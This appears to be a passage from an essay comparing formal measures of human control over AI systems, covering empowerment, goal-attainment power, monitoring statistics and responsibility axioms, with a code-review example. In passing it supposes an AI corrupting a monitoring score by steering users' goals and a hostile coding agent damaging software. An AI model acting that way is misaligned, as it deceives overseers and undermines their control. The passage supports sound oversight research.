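Participants then had to make things of a given size or brightness. For hats, adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time and children 56%. They seldom used the random machine (8% of choices for adults and 23% for children), although it could produce every size they needed. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children picked the one whose output depended on the slot. For play, 59% of adults and 31% of children picked it, and both groups were more interested in the random machine than they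 were for work. Children's choices for play were split almost evenly among the three machines.

In the second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines that each varied the size and brightness of a star. The slot determined only the size on one machine and only the brightness on the other, and the remaining feature was random. If the outcome variable is the whole star, each machine gives 1.58 bits of empowerment, so total empowerment doesn't distinguish them. Most participants still chose the machine that suited their goal. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults kept the machine that controlled size, and to make brighter things, 71% and 88% kept the one that controlled brightness.

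People's choices at work therefore fit empowerment better than a reachable-state count, provided that the outcome variable is the feature they want to change. The experiments do not show whether people prefer empowerment to counterfactual measures, because changing the slot affects the star on average only where empowerment is above zero. A machine built on the matching rule, with a hidden switch that reverses the slots at random, would separate empowerment from single-case dependence. Neither experiment included such a machine or a question for participants about who or what was responsible for the star.

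## Which measure suits which purpose?

People measure control for at least three reasons. A designer wants to know whether a planned system will leave its users any power, and an operator wants to know whether the users of a running system still have any. After an accident, an investigator wants to know whose acts caused it. These people have different information, and a measure that suits one can mislead another.

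### Designing a system

Before anyone uses a system, its designer can simulate how well people would achieve goals that nobody has pursued yet. Goal-attainment power suits this task because it scores such hypothetical attempts. It requires a model of how the world responds, a list of goals, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one.

An error in the model of behaviour can make the calculated power badly wrong. Suppose a designer assumes that the person with the crossed buttons has learned to press the opposite one. The calculation then gives her log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits of power at an exponent of 1. If she has not learned this, she never gets the door she wants, and her power is minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their guarantees apply to the real human only as far as the model is accurate.

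Empowerment can be computed without the goals or the model of behaviour, so it is useful as a one-sided test. If a person has no empowerment over an outcome, nothing she does can give her a say in it. But a high score does not show that she has a say, as the toggle board demonstrated.

Most systems affect more than one person. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into one score:

Combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × each person's power)

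Here ξ is a positive number, and a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful people. If ξ = 1 and a user and a bystander have 2 bits of power each, their combined power is 1 bit. If the AI then raises the user to 4 bits and lowers the bystander to 0, the sum of their scores stays the same, but combined power falls to −0.09 bits. Even unlimited power for the user would only raise it to 0. Heitzig and Potham intend this, since one of their axioms requires that some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who started with equal power.

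### Four conditions on a measure of power

Oberman wants to establish how much power a person could lose to an AI adviser, and sets four conditions for a measure that could do so:

| Condition | What it requires | Measure that fails it, in Oberman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-free | The score does not depend on a probability distribution over possible aims | Turner's POWER |
| Steering, not luck | The score reflects the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the outcomes are | Turner's POWER |
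| Calibrated | The AI scores zero when its messages have no effect, and as much as an AI acting directly when the person always complies | none named |
| Loss-compatible | Subtracting the present score from the original one gives what the person has lost | empowerment |

The toggle board supports the verdict on empowerment. When the AI switches from the board setting to the door setting, the person's empowerment drops from 9 bits to 3.70, a loss of 5.3 bits, just as she gains access to every room. But much of the problem comes from the outcome variable, because if we count only the room she ends up in, she gains 2.32 bits. Oberman keeps empowerment as a sanity check.

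Avoiding a distribution over aims also has a drawback. Oberman calculates a single figure for the loss from the person's own aims at the start of the relationship, so somebody has to know those aims. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to work without that knowledge.

Oberman then measures the human by her guaranteed value and the AI by how far it could move events from her default course. The measure for the AI resembles the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which one party's power over another depends on how far it can change what the other would have done anyway. Oberman uses different measures because we want to know what the human can still count on and how much damage the AI could do. A single measure for both might credit the AI with the human's own resourcefulness, or overlook a message that changes nothing today but closes off her options.

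One objection is that the AI's score ignores whether the person could undo what it does. Suppose the AI sets its staircase switch first, and the person can see the setting before she sets her own. She can always get the light she wants, so her guaranteed value is 1. But if her default is to leave her switch alone, the AI can change the lamp's state, so its power is also 1. Both scores are the maximum, even though she can cancel anything the AI does.

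Oberman concedes some other drawbacks. The AI's score does not distinguish the capacity to destroy from the capacity to help, which Oberman considers correct for a measure of threat. Like empowerment, the score also does not reflect the size of the effect, so an adviser on evacuations would score no higher than an adviser on paint colours if people followed both equally often.

I think the asymmetry is defensible for someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, because that person needs a pessimistic answer. It would be hard to defend in an investigation, where the same conduct would be scored differently depending on whether a human or an AI was responsible.

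### Monitoring a system in use

An operator has records of what people did, but not of what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Goal-attainment power therefore can't be read from the records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that can. It uses two rates:

P = share of episodes in which people attained the goal they were pursuing

Q = average number of goals attained per episode, intended or not, divided by the number of goals on the list

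Q is the rate at which a goal picked at random from the list would come true. The statistic compares the two:

Score = P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The score is zero when people do no better or worse than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation is at least as large as this score. Unlike their earlier bound, this one allows several goals to come true together.

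With eight films and one film per evening, Q is 1/8. The viewer whose AI had learned her taste watched the film she wanted 90.5% of the time and scored 2.28 bits out of a possible 3. The viewer whose AI never recommended the film she wanted watched it 5% of the time and scored 0.05 bits.

That second score is above zero even though 5% is worse than chance. If the AI prevented her from ever seeing the film she wanted, the score would rise to log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits, because an observer could then rule out one film each evening. An operator therefore has to check whether P is above or below Q before interpreting the score.

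The proof also assumes that every goal is equally likely, which will rarely be true of real users. Suppose 90% of viewers want the same film and the AI plays it to everyone. P is 0.9 and Q is still 1/8, so the formula gives 2.25 bits, even though nobody's wish has any effect. One could correct this by pairing each viewer's wish with the film shown to another randomly chosen viewer, and using the share of pairs that match as the chance rate, Q. That share is also 90%, so the score falls to zero.

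Goals are the hardest data to obtain, since most records show what people did, not what they were trying to do. The operator also has to divide the records into episodes with one goal each, and short episodes can miss slow losses. In Oberman's example, a person has an effective horizon of about ten steps, and an adviser who diverts 5% of the probability at each step could deprive her of up to half of all the value available to her.

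Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the score to train the AI, because training on a measurement can reward a system for corrupting it. For example, the AI could steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, or influence what they report as their goal. Even an uncorrupted score can't show how people would manage without the AI, because the records come from a period when it was helping them.

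### Attributing an outcome

Degree of responsibility suits an investigator who wants to know whether a particular act mattered in a single past case. It requires a record of who did what and a model of what would have happened if they had acted differently. It can mislead about fault if used alone, because it ignores what people knew.

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, tried to connect this backward-looking question with a forward-looking one. Forward responsibility is how much a person has to be careful about before acting, and backward responsibility is how much she has to answer for afterwards. Heitzig and Hiller calculate both as differences in the probability of a bad outcome, using a tree of possible choices and events. They separate chance events with known probabilities from events without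 them, and put other people's choices in the second group because they hold that nobody can justifiably excuse themselves by predicting what a free agent will do.

Three of their axioms bear on the disagreements between measures:

- Luck should not change backward responsibility. If two histories contain the same choices at the same decision points, the responsibility is the same.
- Responsibility must be avoidable. Everyone must have some way of acting that is certain to leave them with no backward responsibility.
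- Forward responsibility cannot exceed the largest backward responsibility that the person could still incur.

Suppose an engineer approves a software change with a 10% chance of crashing a server. By the luck axiom, she bears the same responsibility whether or not the server crashes. Average effect satisfies the axiom because it depends only on the probabilities. Single-case dependence and degree of responsibility do not, because they depend on what actually happened.

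The third axiom connects the two kinds of responsibility. In three of the four formulas that Heitzig and Hiller propose, forward responsibility is the largest backward responsibility that any act available at that point could bring. Similarly, empowerment is the maximum of effective empowerment, which depends on how the person acts.

These three axioms are compatible with one another, and three of the four formulas satisfy them all. The conflicts appear when Heitzig and Hiller add further requirements. We can see why from the staircase lamp, if a dark lamp is the bad outcome and the person sets her switch without seeing the AI's. One formula measures the risk she takes:

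Risk of an act = the most it could raise the lowest achievable probability of the bad outcome, in any situation she cannot rule out

Either setting could turn out to be the wrong one, so the risk is 1 whatever she does. She is fully responsible even on evenings when the lamp is lit, and she can't avoid it. Another formula counts only the excess over the safest act:

Negligence = risk of the act − risk of the least risky act available

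The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for either setting of her switch, so she is never responsible. But if the AI also had to choose without seeing her switch, it isn't responsible either, for the same reason, and the lamp can be dark with nobody responsible. Her forward responsibility also rises from 0 to 1 if she can see the AI's switch, which could give people a reason to stay ignorant. Heitzig and Hiller partly address this by making the decision to look part of the tree. Under their worst-case formula, refusing to look then counts as a fault in itself.

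All four formulas satisfy the luck axiom, but none satisfies everything else:

| What backward responsibility measures | Avoidable | Forward responsibility bounded | Somebody is always responsible if nothing is uncertain | Ignorance never lowers forward responsibility | Firing a gun that happens to be empty counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the best-case probability of harm | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
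| Increase in the worst-case probability of harm | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Risk | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Negligence | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Heitzig and Hiller conclude that each requirement can be met by some formula, but that none of their formulas meets them all. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) found that axioms setting a minimum for an individual's contribution conflict with axioms setting a maximum. They ended with two formulas, one for each set of axioms.

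The choice of formula can change a score from 0 to 1. In the 11–0 election, if the winner is the bad outcome, each vote for that candidate scores 0 by the plain dependence test and 1/6 by Chockler and Halpern's definition. It scores 1 by either risk or negligence, because the voter could not have ruled out that the vote would be decisive.

Hiller and colleagues argue that causing an outcome and raising its probability are separate grounds for responsibility. Someone may raise the probability of a disaster that never happens, or cause a disaster through an act that made it less likely. If Hiller and colleagues are right, a single number would not distinguish a careless act that did no harm from a careful one that did, so an investigator should report two findings: whether the outcome depended on the act, and how much the act raised the risk given what the person could have known.

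### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control without a formula, as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. It lists four requirements. The person or group must be able to set and change goals. They must have a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. They must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system must have compatible goals.

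Much of this overlaps with the formal measures. Goal-attainment power is meant to measure reliable achievement, and the capacity to deal with disturbances is close to empowerment. Excluding foregone conclusions serves the same purpose as subtracting the chance rate in the monitoring statistic. With that exclusion, the bystander in a city that will evacuate anyway does not control the evacuation.

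None of the measures captures the ability to set goals. Goal-attainment power starts from a fixed list of goals, so it would not detect that a person had stopped forming her own. The control loop also draws attention to whether a person notices a problem in time to use her options.

Chin and colleagues also stress that control depends on who holds it and at what level. An engineer may lose control of how a program works internally but keep control of what it does for customers. People can also lose control without an AI gaining any, as when the AI's hidden coin toss made the person's lamp switch useless. But the definition gives no way to decide how much reliability is enough, or to compare two systems that each fall short in some respect.

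### A profile for code review

No single measure suits every purpose, but several can be reported side by side. Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a company's software, and no change takes effect until an engineer approves it. The figures below are invented, except for the approval rate.

She can approve or reject each change, so she has 1 bit of empowerment over whether it takes effect. If she approves 97% of them, the highest rate in the published data, her effective empowerment is at most h(0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits per change. It may be lower, because her decision may be predictable from the change's contents. A low figure is no cause for concern if she rejects the right 3%, which the company could test by planting faulty changes.

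To find out whether the software depends on her wishes, the company could randomly assign her one of four requirements for each task, such as speed or compatibility with older versions. Suppose the finished code meets the assigned requirement 70% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. On average it meets 1.9 of the four, so the chance rate is 47.5%, and the monitoring score is 0.15 bits out of a possible 2. The company should also skip the review on some tasks. If the code for those tasks still meets the assigned requirement 70% of the time, her wishes affect the code through her instructions to the agent, and her power to reject changes adds little.

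For the last part of the profile, suppose the team completes 18 features a quarter with the agent and would complete 5 if it stopped helping. If the agent becomes hostile, she can reject everything it proposes, and the team still completes 5. A binding veto therefore makes obstruction no worse than withdrawal.

| Part of the profile | Result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 1 bit per change | rules on who can put changes into effect |
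| Use of options | at most 0.19 bits per change | review records and planted faults |
| Dependence on her wishes | 70%, compared with 47.5% by chance | randomly assigned requirements |
| What survives without the agent's cooperation | 5 of 18 features | a trial period without the agent |

The last row is the easiest to overestimate. It assumes she would know when to start rejecting changes and the company could live with 5 features. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how each assumption can fail: a person may approve a decision she cannot properly evaluate, and an organisation may be entitled to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. Oberman adds that unassisted skills fade with disuse, so a trial from last year may no longer be accurate. Rejecting new changes also does not undo harmful ones she has already approved.

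The four rows can change independently. If the company lets the agent apply small changes by itself, the engineer loses her options over those changes, and a hostile agent could damage the existing software before anyone noticed. The third row might not change, as long as the agent kept following her instructions.
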